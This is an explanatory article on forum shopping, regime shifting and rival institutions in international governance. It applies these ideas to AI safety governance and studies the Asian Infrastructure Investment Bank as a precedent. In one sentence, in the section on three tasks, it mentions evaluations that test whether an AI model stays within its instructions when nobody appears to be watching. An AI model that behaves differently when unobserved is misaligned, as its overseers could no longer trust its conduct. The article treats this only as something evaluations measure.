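# Forum shopping and parallel institutions in international AI safety governance

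## What do forum shopping and parallel institutions mean?

International AI safety governance is the set of agreements, organisations and informal arrangements through which governments try to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. No single body is in charge. A government worried about a dangerous AI system can raise the matter at the United Nations, with a small group of allies, at a meeting of technical agencies or in direct talks with one rival. Since July 2026 there has also been the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It is unclear whether these arrangements will become competing forums with different members and rules, or whether many bodies can work on the same subject without interfering with each other.

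In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the bodies then taking up AI and could not tell whether they would organise themselves or conflict. Development finance is the obvious precedent, since some observers expected it to split into rival camps after China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016. The terms for discussing such splits predate both cases. They come mostly from work on trade, patents, refugees and the climate, and before that from the courts.

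### From the courts to international bodies

In law, forum shopping means choosing the court most likely to give a favourable outcome from among those that could properly hear a case, roughly as FindLaw's *Forum Shopping* defines it. American litigants have unusual freedom to do this. Dodson (2025), in *The Culture of Forum Shopping in the United States*, describes plaintiffs choosing between federal and state courts, between states, and even between individual judges. Lawyers mostly use the phrase as a reproach, but Juenger notes in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International* that the practice remains popular and that some judges have accepted it as ordinary litigation strategy.

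States do much the same. A government that belongs to both a regional trade agreement and the World Trade Organization (WTO) can often file a complaint under either one, or choose not to file. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, set out to explain how governments make this choice. More broadly, forum shopping means taking a question to whichever international body is most likely to give the result one wants, when several could handle it.

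Election monitoring is a good example because the result is a judgement about facts. Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* summarises a study by Judith Kelley in which governments sought out the monitors they expected to be most lenient. When monitors disagreed, governments used the disagreement to defend suspect elections. Kelley's study also suggests that having several monitors may have had a benefit, since fewer states might have let monitors in at all if the UN had become the leading one.

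Forum shopping need not imply bad faith. Cihon and colleagues give the case of campaigners against autonomous weapons who, tired of slow UN talks, threatened to take their cause to a new forum, as opponents of landmines had done with the Ottawa Treaty. But states also pick weak forums to placate voters at home. It is unclear how common forum shopping is. Christina Davis, a contributor to Alter and Meunier's collection, suspects that real opportunities to choose a forum are rarer than scholars imagine.

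### Moving the rules, or founding a new body

In international relations, a "regime" is a set of rules, norms and procedures that states expect one another to follow on a given subject. Regime shifting is moving a question from one existing international body to another with more favourable rules or members. Alter and Meunier distinguish it from forum shopping by its aim, which is to change the rules that govern everyone's later decisions rather than to win a single favourable decision.

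In competitive regime creation, dissatisfied states create a new body to challenge the rules or practices of an existing one. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) use the title phrase for both regime shifting and competitive regime creation. The term applies only when a coalition dissatisfied with an institution that already has a mission and rules turns to a different institution, and the second institution's rules or practices conflict with the first's or significantly modify them. A dispute within one organisation, such as clashing resolutions from the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, does not qualify.

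Intellectual property shows how the strategies differ in practice. In the late 1970s, American companies began to press for stronger protection of their patents in developing countries. They went first to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for the subject, and asked for changes to the Paris Convention on patents. But WIPO gave every country one vote, and developing countries wanted lower minimum standards for themselves. The talks produced no agreement. Rich countries had earlier preferred WIPO and, according to Cihon and colleagues, had tried to move the subject there to keep it away from the UN's trade and development conference.

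The United States and other developed countries then brought intellectual property into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose Uruguay Round of negotiations produced the WTO. Developing countries thought they could confine the talks mainly to counterfeit goods. According to Morse and Keohane, they misread the developed countries' intentions and gave in under the threat of American trade sanctions and exclusion from the new trade system. The resulting 1994 agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) was almost identical to a draft that the GATT secretariat had offered on take-it-or-leave-it terms. TRIPS sets minimum standards for every WTO member, and members can enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure.

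This was regime shifting. It would have been forum shopping if anyone had sought a ruling on a particular patent, and competitive regime creation if anyone had founded a patent organisation for like-minded countries only. Competitive regime creation has occurred in global health, where donor countries, international organisations and private foundations set up new bodies such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Morse and Keohane count these bodies as a challenge to the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority.

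Developing countries then used the same strategy. Helfer (2009) studies their use of it in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, and Alter and Meunier describe the steps. After losing at the WTO, these countries turned to bodies with other priorities, including the World Health Organization and the forums on biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. They obtained statements and rules there on how to balance patents against aims such as public health, then used them at the WTO to argue for exceptions.

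Part of this was what Alter and Meunier, following earlier authors, call strategic inconsistency, which means writing a contradictory rule in a second venue to gain more choice over which rule to follow. The core requirements of TRIPS survived, but developing countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent interests might have liked, and they were better able to resist bilateral deals that went beyond TRIPS. The weak side's move created room for exceptions, which was far less than the binding treaty with enforcement that the strong side's move had produced.

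WIPO also survived. In 1994 and 1995 its members had it help countries comply with TRIPS, a treaty of its rival, the WTO. Later, when WTO negotiations stalled, WIPO regained some of its standing as the place to negotiate new agreements.

### Regime complexes and parallel institutions

Two decades of moves and counter-moves left several international bodies regulating intellectual property. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) names five, including the UN's food and health agencies. Together they form a regime complex, a set of international bodies with overlapping roles on one subject and no settled hierarchy.

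In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) emphasize the lack of hierarchy among international institutions. Rules overlap within countries too, but there a court or legislature can usually decide which one prevails. Internationally, the UN Charter claims precedence over other treaties, and the European Court of Justice claims precedence for European law. These claims conflicted in 2008, when the European court struck down the regulation implementing a Security Council asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because it had denied him a defence. The Council later created an ombudsperson to review such cases, but did so under pressure, since no court above both bodies could order it to.

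A parallel institution is a new body whose tasks overlap with those of an older one and whose founders control it differently. The older body is the incumbent institution. Stuenkel (2017), in *New Development Banks as Horizontal International Bypasses*, has this sort of thing in mind when describing new banks that provide services similar to the World Bank's. (Usage varies. Alter and Meunier call regimes parallel when they have no direct overlap at all, which is nearly the reverse.)

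A parallel institution is not necessarily a rival. A new bank might lend for the same kinds of roads and dams as an existing one, under much the same rules. It would be a parallel institution, but it would fail Morse and Keohane's test for contested multilateralism because the two banks' rules would not conflict. It could still change the politics of the existing bank by giving borrowers an outside option, meaning what a state can get if it stops relying on the existing institution.

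### Degrees of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of one subject among bodies with different members, rules or aims. These bodies may cooperate, ignore one another or conflict. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) treats fragmentation as a matter of degree, because almost every subject in world politics is fragmented. It sorts cases by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their core norms conflict, and what positions the important states take.

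| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | One core body, others closely tied to it | Core bodies, others loosely tied to them | Separate bodies with little connection |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
| Important states | All support the same bodies | Some stay outside but cooperate | Support different bodies |

The ozone treaties are their synergistic case. Governments have amended the 1987 Montreal Protocol several times, and not every government has ratified every amendment, so some are bound by more rules than others. All of these rules still fall under one convention. Climate policy, as it stood in 2009, was mainly cooperative. Almost every state belonged to the UN climate convention, but the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits.

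Their example of conflictive fragmentation is the part of the patents dispute that concerns ownership of plant genetic resources. The Convention on Biological Diversity gives states sovereign rights over biological resources, whereas TRIPS is meant to strengthen and harmonise private intellectual property. The United States did not ratify the biodiversity convention, and governments on both sides then signed regional and bilateral agreements favouring one approach or the other, which one scholar likened to an arms race.

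The categories overlap. Biermann and colleagues found elements of all three in climate governance alone, and they expect some subjects to move from one type to another over time. How fragmented a subject looks also depends on how broadly it is defined: "the environment" looks more fragmented than "ozone", and "AI" will presumably look more fragmented than the testing of a few powerful models. The number of organisations is a poor guide to the type of fragmentation, because a dozen bodies with compatible norms may amount to cooperative fragmentation, while two can be enough for the conflictive kind if the major powers back different ones.

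### Clubs and universal bodies

Some international bodies are clubs, which select their members, and others are universal, open to all states. A club can usually agree faster and ask more of its members. Excluding countries tends to become a problem later, when the club needs the ones it left out.

The Montreal Protocol eventually succeeded, but it began as an agreement that rich countries negotiated quickly among themselves. Two years after its adoption, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined from among the thirteen developing countries whose use of ozone-depleting chemicals appeared to be rising fastest. China and India agreed to ratify only after the parties had substantially changed the treaty's basic structure. Biermann and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that countries outside an initial agreement will simply join later.

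Seeking universal membership can weaken an agreement's rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues think any central AI organisation would face the same dilemma and struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership.

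People can disagree about what the same club did. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which the United States backed in 2005, departed from key features of the UN climate regime. Biermann and colleagues treat it as a sign of conflictive fragmentation, since it offered governments an alternative that might weaken their reasons to accept binding commitments. Cihon and colleagues report the opposite view, that it helped by drawing non-binding commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. The disagreement depends on whether those countries would otherwise have accepted stricter commitments or none.

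### Three tasks that need more than one government

The same question applies to AI, and the answer probably depends on the task governments want done. The most pressing tasks concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Developers and governments rely on evaluation, which means testing a model to measure what it can do and how it behaves. A test might measure how much help a model gives to someone planning a cyberattack, or whether it stays within its instructions when nobody appears to be watching.

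**Verification** means checking that a state or company is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. If two rival governments promise to limit some kind of AI development, each will want evidence it can trust that the other is complying. This evidence is hard to get if each government answers only to a body that the other has not joined.

**Shared evaluation standards** make a test result from one country meaningful in another. Without them, a developer or government might look for the most lenient tester, much as governments looked for friendly election monitors. One partial remedy is mutual recognition, in which bodies agree to accept each other's tests or certificates.

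**Crisis coordination** is joint action during a serious incident, such as an AI-driven attack spreading across borders. It needs an incident channel, an agreed line governments use to warn one another of serious AI incidents. Several overlapping channels could provide a backup if one fails, or could leave officials unsure which warning to trust and whom to call.

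## Why do states build rival institutions?

A new international organisation takes years to negotiate and often repeats work that an older one already does. *Your Place or Mine?* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2015) treats the creation of such organisations as a puzzle, because governments would usually be expected to use existing ones and save the effort of setting up another.

Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal, in a 2013 book that Morse and Keohane treat as complementary to their own work, set out four choices for states: use the existing institution, select another, change one, or create one. The choices run roughly from least to most demanding. Leaders have limited time and information and do not compare every possible design, which helps to explain why existing institutions survive even large changes in their environment. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*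 (Faude and Parizek, 2020) places regime shifting and competitive regime creation among the most demanding options. A rival institution therefore usually means that an easier option failed, and theories differ over why.

### From dissatisfaction to a rival body

The path Morse and Keohane describe begins with a coalition that wants to change an institution but cannot do so from inside. The dissatisfaction usually has an outside cause, such as a terrorist attack or new lobbying by a domestic industry. If the coalition has no alternative to the institution, the institution stays the same.

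If the coalition has an outside option, the institution's supporters should normally give way, since they would lose authority if the work went elsewhere. Morse and Keohane see two reasons why they might not. The supporters may doubt that the option exists, because any dissatisfied government has an incentive to claim one. Or they may believe the claim but fail to act because a veto player (an actor that can block change, such as a state or a secretariat) would lose by the reform. The coalition may then move to another body or found one.

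When states credibly threaten to build a rival institution and no one can veto reform, the existing institution reforms and the rival is never built. The rival institutions we can observe therefore mostly result from failed bargains, and counting them misses the threats that succeeded.

The Security Council's doubt that the European court would rule against it played a large part in the Kadi dispute. Sweden complained about the Council's sanctions list as early as 2002, when it tried and at first failed to get three of its citizens removed. In January 2008 an adviser to the court publicly concluded that the European regulation enforcing the list violated basic rights. The Council still did not adjust, even though France and Britain hold permanent seats on it. Morse and Keohane infer that its members did not think an adverse ruling likely enough to act on.

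After losing in court, the Security Council appointed an ombudsperson, who at first could only report observations. In 2010 a lower European court annulled the replacement regulation, and the Council made a further concession. Until 2011, its sanctions committee could remove a name from the list only by consensus. From then on, if the ombudsperson recommended removing a name, it came off unless the committee agreed by consensus to keep it.

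The World Health Organization (WHO) made a similar misjudgement over vaccines. In 1990 it agreed with UNICEF, the World Bank and others to form a Children's Vaccine Initiative, then brought the initiative under its control, which prevented a rival for a while. But WHO favoured its own vaccine programmes and limited the initiative's dealings with industry. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank in the late 1990s, WHO announced that it would close the initiative. In 2000 the critics founded what is now Gavi, outside WHO and with heavy support from the Gates Foundation.

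In other cases the obstacle was an institution that could not easily change:

- **Renewable energy.** Governments founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the first oil shock, and its membership rules and focus on fossil fuels proved hard to shift. Germany, backed by Denmark and Spain, led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009 against resistance from the IEA's secretariat and the United States. Four years later the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members had signed up to it.
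- **Weapons at sea.** In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles and had to release it two days later, because the law of the sea gave no basis for seizing the cargo. Amending that law was impractical for the United States, whose Senate had never ratified the treaty. In 2003 it formed the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners, an informal group whose members sign agreements that make it easier to board one another's ships.
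- **Landmines and cluster munitions.** Governments that failed to strengthen a weak UN weapons convention negotiated separate treaties, signed in 1997 and 2008. The United States, China and Russia opposed both.
- **AIDS.** Donors thought WHO's approach too narrowly medical and began moving money into bilateral aid. UN agencies may have accepted the joint programme UNAIDS, which began work in 1996, only because donors threatened to move more. WHO kept a large AIDS department anyway, so the new body mostly added one more organisation to an already crowded subject.

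The Proliferation Security Initiative is perhaps the most surprising of these cases, since the United States had the navy to act alone. The United States chose partners because it needed smaller countries to change their own laws. With the landmine treaties, the same strategy worked against the strongest military powers, at least in getting the treaties signed.

Morse and Keohane drew four hypotheses from these cases but did not test them. Contested multilateralism should be more common after major crises, and where several centres of authority already overlap, an institution needs unanimity to change its rules, or governments have delegated work to a bureaucracy they cannot easily control. Every challenging coalition in their sample consisted of developed countries, sometimes with NGOs, though they do not think this is a general rule.

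Morse and Keohane also say they are offering a concept, with no theory to explain it. In her reply, *Contested or competitive multilateralism?* (2016), de Búrca asks what the concept adds, given that lawyers and political scientists already had accounts of competing regimes, fragmented law and regime complexity. The best answer is probably the sequence of failed reform followed by a deliberate decision to go elsewhere. But Morse and Keohane found that sequence in cases where a challenge did occur, so their evidence cannot show how often the same conditions led to a compromise or to nothing.

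### Complaints and capture

Faude and Fuss distinguish a coalition's dissatisfaction with an institution's substantive rules, with how it makes decisions, and with how well it fits the problem. Germany's complaint about the IEA was largely about substance, China's complaint about the World Bank was largely about votes, and the donors' complaint about WHO and AIDS was about fit. A reform that addresses one kind of complaint may do nothing for another. More votes at the World Bank might have partly satisfied China, but more votes at the IEA would not have given Germany an agency devoted to renewables.

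Urpelainen and Van de Graaf model the choice as a bargain between two states. A challenger threatens to create a new institution, and a defender can offer to reform the existing one. The offer may fail if particular interests have captured the institution, meaning that they can run it for their own benefit. The IEA again fits fairly well, since the countries that gained most from it had strong fossil-fuel and nuclear industries.

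Capture doesn't fully explain why states build rival institutions, because even a group that controls an institution has reason to concede enough to keep the others from leaving. Faude and Parizek think the more fundamental problem is information. The states challenging an institution know how determined they are, but the states defending it don't and can reasonably guess wrong.

### A bargaining example

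In this example, a challenger wants to reform an incumbent institution and threatens to found a rival. The invented numbers below show how much each side values each possible outcome.

| Outcome | Challenger | Incumbent's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4 | 6 |
| Reform | 7 | 4 |
| Rival body | 8 minus the founding cost | 3 |

If founding the rival costs 3, the challenger gets 5 by going ahead and 4 from the status quo, so its threat is credible. Both sides do better with reform (7 and 4) than with a split (5 and 3), so they would agree on reform if both knew the cost.

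If founding a rival body lowers the challenger's payoff by 5, leaving it only 3, its threat to found one is a bluff. If the existing institution's supporters knew this, they would refuse reform and keep their 6.

The trouble starts when only the challenger knows the cost. Let *p* be the probability, as the supporters see it, that the cost is low. Reform gives them 4 for certain. Refusing gives them 3 if the challenger was serious and 6 if it was bluffing, so on average:

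3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*

Refusing is worth more than 4 whenever *p* is below two thirds. If they think the chances are even, refusing is worth 4.5 to them, so they refuse. If the challenger turns out to be serious, it founds a rival institution, and both sides end up worse off than they would have been with reform, even though both acted rationally.

The two-thirds threshold is what the supporters lose by reforming (6 − 4 = 2) divided by what they lose in a split (6 − 3 = 3). If a split would leave them with 0, the threshold falls to one third. Supporters should therefore need less evidence before agreeing to reform when a split would do them more damage.

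A challenger can show that it is serious by founding the rival institution, because a bluffer loses more by doing so than a serious challenger does. Saying that it is serious would not be enough, since a bluffer would say the same. An expensive gesture, such as a grand summit, does not help either if it reduces both payoffs equally, because a bluffer would accept a larger loss to be believed. A serious challenger gains 2 from being believed, since it gets 7 from reform and would get 5 from its rival body. A bluffer gains 3, since it gets 7 from reform and would otherwise be stuck with 4.

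### Founding a rival as a signal

Faude and Parizek argue that founding a rival institution can show that states are serious about changing the existing one. Complaining inside an institution is easy, so it reveals little about a state's resolve. Gradually ignoring the institution's rules has some consequences for the challenger, but the slowness may suggest it is not ready for a confrontation. Founding a rival is abrupt and risky, and it requires political capital that a half-hearted coalition would not commit. Unlike acting alone, it also shows that the challengers still want to cooperate with other countries.

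In their model, each side cooperates by adjusting its behaviour towards what the other wants. Each group wants the other to adjust a great deal while adjusting little itself. When the challengers leave for a rival body, both groups make only the small adjustments they prefer, the same result as mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The conflicting rules also make it harder to predict what other states will do and to monitor whether they keep their commitments.

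It follows that in the short run a rival institution leaves the two groups worse off overall, and leaves each group worse off unless the status quo was extremely lopsided. In the long run it may help, because the defenders have learned that the challengers were serious. Both sides would now prefer two compatible institutions to two conflicting ones, though each wants the other to do most of the adapting. They can reach compatibility through a series of small concessions, and the two institutions may end up governing the subject jointly or dividing it between them.

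In the numbers above, suppose that the two sides make their institutions compatible after the split, which raises the challenger's 8 to 8.5 and the supporters' 3 to 4. After subtracting the founding cost of 3, the challenger has 5.5, which is more than the 5 it would get from a lasting split but less than the 7 it would have had from reform at the start. A bluffer with a founding cost of 5 would end up with 3.5, less than it would have had by staying in the existing institution, so the signal remains honest. If settlements gave the challenger more than 9 before costs, the signal would no longer be honest, because bluffers would found institutions too.

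In the example, the founding cost is 3, so the challenger gains from its rival body immediately, even without a settlement. Faude and Parizek set this case aside as uninteresting and concentrate on challengers who lose at first. Such a challenger is betting that the other side will make concessions later, but the other side might wait to see whether the challenger tires of its losses. A challenger who gains at once can leave the split as it is. The prospects for reconciliation therefore depend a good deal on which kind of challenger a real government resembles.

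Their evidence comes from two cases, the AIIB and trade in genetically modified crops. They concede that the new bank adapted to the World Bank more than the reverse. In the second case, WTO rules allowed a country to restrict genetically modified crops only if a sound scientific analysis showed a hazard or an international standard supported the restriction. These rules suited exporters, led by the United States. The European Union wanted a precautionary rule, under which a country could restrict a product before anyone had proved harm.

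Importing countries could not change the WTO's rules on genetically modified products, so around 2000 they moved the issue to the Convention on Biological Diversity and adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which allows precautionary restrictions. The United States and Canada tried to bring the issue back to the WTO and failed. For some years the two sets of rules contradicted each other and markets for these products fragmented, at a cost to both importers and exporters.

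The Protocol's rules and the WTO's then moved closer together. The Protocol's drafters had already tried to avoid directly contradicting the WTO, and the Protocol's main procedure does not cover a considerable part of the trade. Earlier WTO rulings had rejected the precautionary principle, but Faude and Parizek read the 2006 ruling in a dispute between the United States and the European Union as allowing each country to choose how strictly to regulate its own market.

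This is reasonable evidence that conflicting institutions can reach a truce, but weaker evidence for signalling. WTO negotiations had deadlocked, and adjudicators changed position. Exporting governments did not offer better terms because they had concluded that the importers were serious. Faude and Parizek acknowledge this and leave the role of adjudicatory bodies to future research.

Some of Morse and Keohane's cases fit the signalling theory too. The IEA appears to have become more positive about renewables after Germany and its partners founded IRENA, and the Security Council conceded more after the second European ruling than after the first. The landmine treaties fit less well, because the major military powers stayed opposed.

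That may be because the two sides were so unequal. Faude and Parizek limit their theory to conflicts in which existing gains are unevenly shared, both groups are cohesive and about equally powerful, the deadlock comes from doubt about the challengers' resolve, and both sides are willing to trade concessions afterwards. They admit that few present cases meet all these conditions. The last condition also comes close to assuming the result. Both of their cases ended in accommodation, and they describe them as probes of the theory's plausibility, so we can learn little from them about how often rivals fail to reconcile.

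### When accommodation weakens the rules

Even a successful accommodation can leave the rules worse if the older institution keeps its members by dropping safeguards. The editors of *Global Constitutionalism*, introducing a set of replies in *Agora* (2016), noted that Morse and Keohane did not discuss how contestation affects legal limits on international power. In *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016) argue that the effect depends on who is contesting. Governments usually hold power in international institutions and tend to want fewer constraints on it. Individuals and civil-society groups are usually subject to that power, as weak states sometimes are, and they want more constraints.

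Their main example of contestation by governments is the euro crisis. EU law barred member states from taking on one another's debts, and changing the treaties looked too slow. Euro-area governments set up the European Stability Mechanism outside the EU's legal framework to lend to countries in distress on strict conditions. These conditions affected health care, education and labour law. People affected by them asked the European Court of Justice to review the conditions, without success.

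The opposite happened in the Kadi case. Morse and Keohane describe it as a challenge led by an institution, the European court. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl credit the people on the sanctions list and their supporters, who could not get a hearing at the Security Council and sought one elsewhere. The result was a fairer procedure. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl's account seems to better describe how the case began, but the Council listened because the court could block the sanctions across Europe.

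Governments and private groups also face different obstacles. A government can nearly always find or create another institution, but doing so risks its reputation as a reliable partner. Private groups have little such reputation to lose, but few international bodies will admit them.

Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl apply the argument only to disputes over how an institution exercises power, so it does not cover policy disputes like the one that produced IRENA. They also counted the AIIB as a challenge by governments that would weaken accountability at the World Bank, but they were writing in the year the AIIB opened, before it had much of a lending record.

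### How existing institutions shape the choice

What dissatisfied governments do next also depends on how the existing institutions relate to one another. Scholars of regime complexes have begun to compare them on two features. One is authority: whether some institutions accept another's right to set the rules. The other is differentiation: whether the institutions do different jobs or cover different regions, or could easily substitute for one another. (The comparison takes in subjects with a clear lead institution, which stricter definitions of a regime complex leave out.)

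Clear authority discourages conflicting rules, which leaves governments less room to shop for lenient ones. But when talks in the lead institution stall, governments may have nowhere else to take the problem. Differentiation between institutions also limits forum shopping, because a government cannot swap one body for another that does something different. Combining the two features gives four predictions.

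| | Little or no hierarchy | Clear hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Moderate compliance and little forum shopping; dissatisfied states tend to found new bodies. Example: climate change | Strongest compliance and little forum shopping; states mostly fight inside existing bodies. Example: financial regulation |
| Similar tasks | Weakest compliance and most forum shopping; states both shift and create. Example: biodiversity | Moderate compliance and some forum shopping; states shift more often than they create. Example: peacekeeping |

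Financial regulation has more than twenty standard-setting bodies, in areas such as banking, securities and accounting, working under the Financial Stability Board. Emerging economies have been unhappy with their own influence in this system but have not promoted alternatives. In peacekeeping, many regional organisations do similar work, but they rely on UN resources and generally prefer to operate under UN authority, which limits disputes among them.

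A group of scholars applied the scheme to eight regime complexes and found that most matched it, with some exceptions. In the euro crisis, governments changed their policies more than the scheme predicts for overlapping institutions with no clear leader, apparently because the major states made those institutions work together. In education, which UNESCO dominated, compliance in the 1960s was lower than the scheme predicts. The categories are useful for forming expectations, but determined governments can evidently make a badly organised set of institutions perform better than expected.

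A set of institutions can also move between parts of the table. Institutions for new subjects now tend to start with similar tasks and no hierarchy, because governments create them without settling how they relate to older ones. AI institutions would probably start there too. Competition should then make their roles more distinct, as some gain authority and others retreat into specialised work. The institutions dealing with trade in genetically modified products went through intense conflict before they accommodated one another, as did those dealing with patents on AIDS drugs. Governments can interrupt this process by preventing the institutions they control from reaching such an accommodation.

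## What happened when development finance split?

China founded the AIIB after years of asking for more votes in existing institutions. Larger shareholders have more votes at both the World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. China's economy had grown much faster than its share of the votes. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies more weight, but the change needed American approval, which Congress withheld until December 2015. China also wanted a larger vote at the World Bank. According to *10 Years of Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, a critical assessment by the German environmental group urgewald, European governments supported this but Congress blocked it.

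The US administration had agreed to the IMF reform but could not get it through Congress, which was the veto player in Morse and Keohane's terms.

There were other motives besides votes. Borrowers complained that the World Bank was slow and demanding, and Asia needed far more infrastructure than existing lenders would finance. Chinese officials were also looking for ways to use the country's growing foreign-exchange reserves, as Gordon (2025) reports in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's first president defends China's role*.

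President Xi Jinping proposed the new bank in late 2013. The Obama administration lobbied allies to stay out and warned that a Chinese-led bank would dilute environmental and social standards. Jin Liqun, later the bank's first president, asked the American ambassador in Beijing to tone down the opposition (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, *Strategic Evaluations*, 2025). The lobbying continued and worked for a few months.

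On 12 March 2015 Britain announced that it would join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The German government told its parliament that it could influence the bank's standards only as a member, although the bank had not yet published any standards. The United States and Japan stayed out. The bank started with 57 founding members.

### Who controls the AIIB?

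During the negotiations, China proposed doubling the AIIB's planned capital from $50 billion to $100 billion. China's share was $29.8 billion, according to the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *The State of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2024). Members paid a fifth of their share in cash and guaranteed the rest. At most development banks the cash portion is below a tenth, so AIIB votes were relatively expensive. In *Institutional Innovation by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, Ransdell (2018) thinks this probably discouraged countries outside Asia from seeking more votes.

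Chinese negotiators accepted a smaller share than they might have had, to calm fears that China would run the bank alone. They kept enough to block major decisions, as these 2025 figures from urgewald show.

| Member or voting group | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| China | 26.5% |
| Euro-area members | 15.3% |
| Other European group | 7.3% |
| India | 7.6% |
| Russia | 6.0% |
| Everyone else | 37.4% |

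The most important decisions need 75% of the votes. Members other than China have about 73.5%, so China can block any of these decisions. The two European groups together have 22.6%, slightly too little to block one. Jin has pointed out that members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, could also block a decision if they voted together. But they sit in six different voting groups, which makes coordination difficult.

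The AIIB's twelve directors live in their own countries and do the job part-time, whereas the World Bank's directors work at its headquarters. The AIIB's president can approve loans of up to $300 million to governments without a board vote, though any director can ask for one. Germany argued unsuccessfully for a resident board. In Gordon's interview, Jin defends the arrangement by arguing that directors who approve individual projects can no longer hold managers responsible for them. One objection is that part-time directors living abroad will find out less about what the managers are doing.

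Other parts of the design are quite conservative. Ransdell found that the AIIB's founding agreement sometimes copies the language of the charter of the Asian Development Bank, an older regional lender led by Japan and the United States. A country can apply to join the AIIB if it belongs to the Asian Development Bank or to the World Bank's main lending arm. But AIIB members can vote to let the bank lend up to two and a half times its subscribed capital, while the Asian Development Bank's charter limits lending to the amount of its subscribed capital.

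Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up a second new lender, the New Development Bank, at about the same time. The founders took equal shares, and none has a veto. The bank therefore addresses complaints about unequal voting power more fully than the AIIB, where one country holds more than a quarter of the votes. But it grew slowly and attracted far fewer members, and most research on rivalry with the World Bank concerns the AIIB.

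### The first ten years

By early 2026 the AIIB had 110 members, more than any other multilateral development bank except the World Bank. *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu, 2026) reports that it had financed roughly $70 billion in over 300 projects. It is still fairly small. Gordon puts its assets at $66 billion, compared with $130 billion for the Asian Development Bank and $411 billion for the World Bank. It has about 700 staff to the World Bank's 20,000 and offers no cheap loans to the poorest countries.

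Countries have remained members of the AIIB despite considerable political tension. India has a difficult relationship with China and has refused to endorse the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. But it is still the bank's second-largest shareholder and one of its largest borrowers.

The most serious break came in 2023, when the bank's Canadian head of communications resigned and alleged that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated it. Canada suspended its participation. Within about three weeks, the bank published an internal review that rejected the allegations. Norway and the Netherlands called for an outside investigation, but European members generally rejected leaving.

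In January 2026 Jin handed over to Zou Jiayi. Both are former Chinese vice ministers of finance with experience on the World Bank's board, but Zou has closer ties to the Party, having held senior posts in its anti-corruption arm. Zou has promised continuity.

The AIIB began by working largely through the older banks. In 2020, only seven of its 27 new projects were its own. The other 20 were joint projects with a partner, usually under the partner's environmental and social rules. Other development banks still lead more than a third of its portfolio and share the work of checking the projects.

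The AIIB now also supports the World Bank. In 2023 it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments (American University, 2025). If a borrower fails to repay a guaranteed loan, the AIIB bears the loss. The World Bank can therefore hold less capital against those loans and lend more elsewhere. The AIIB has since discussed similar deals with the Asian and Inter-American development banks.

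Zhu concludes that the founders never meant the AIIB to replace the World Bank, and that American attacks on the older banks would hurt the AIIB too. Zhu is probably right about the AIIB's interests, because the bank, though a parallel institution, relies on its supposed rivals for projects and expertise. In Biermann and colleagues' terms, this is closer to cooperative than to conflictive fragmentation. The United States is not a member of the AIIB, but most other major economies belong to both banks.

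### Did borrowers turn away from the World Bank?

Banks that cooperate can still compete for borrowers. *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2023) tested whether developing countries that helped found the AIIB then took fewer World Bank projects. It covered 155 countries, including 31 founders, from 1992 to 2019, and counted the infrastructure projects the World Bank approved for each country each year. It focused on founders because they had defied public American pressure to stay out of the AIIB.

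Founders and other countries had already followed different borrowing paths before 2016, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The study used a statistical model to predict how many projects the founders would have received if they had not founded the bank. The model based its predictions on each country's earlier pattern and on trends common to many countries.

Founders received an average of 2.28 new infrastructure projects a year after the AIIB opened. The estimated loss was 0.66 projects a year, or about 22% of the 2.94 they would have received without the AIIB, according to the model. The loss was largest in 2017 and smaller in 2018. By 2019 the estimate was still negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

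The authors ran several checks:

- **An earlier start date.** When they pretended that the AIIB had opened in 2014, they found almost no effect before 2016. This makes it less likely that founders were already leaving.
- **Other kinds of project.** Education, health and similar projects did not fall. The AIIB financed only infrastructure in this period, so founders still needed the World Bank for these.
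- **Later members.** Countries that joined the AIIB after its launch showed no drop.
- **Money lent.** The amount the World Bank committed to founders' infrastructure also seemed to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to be reliable.

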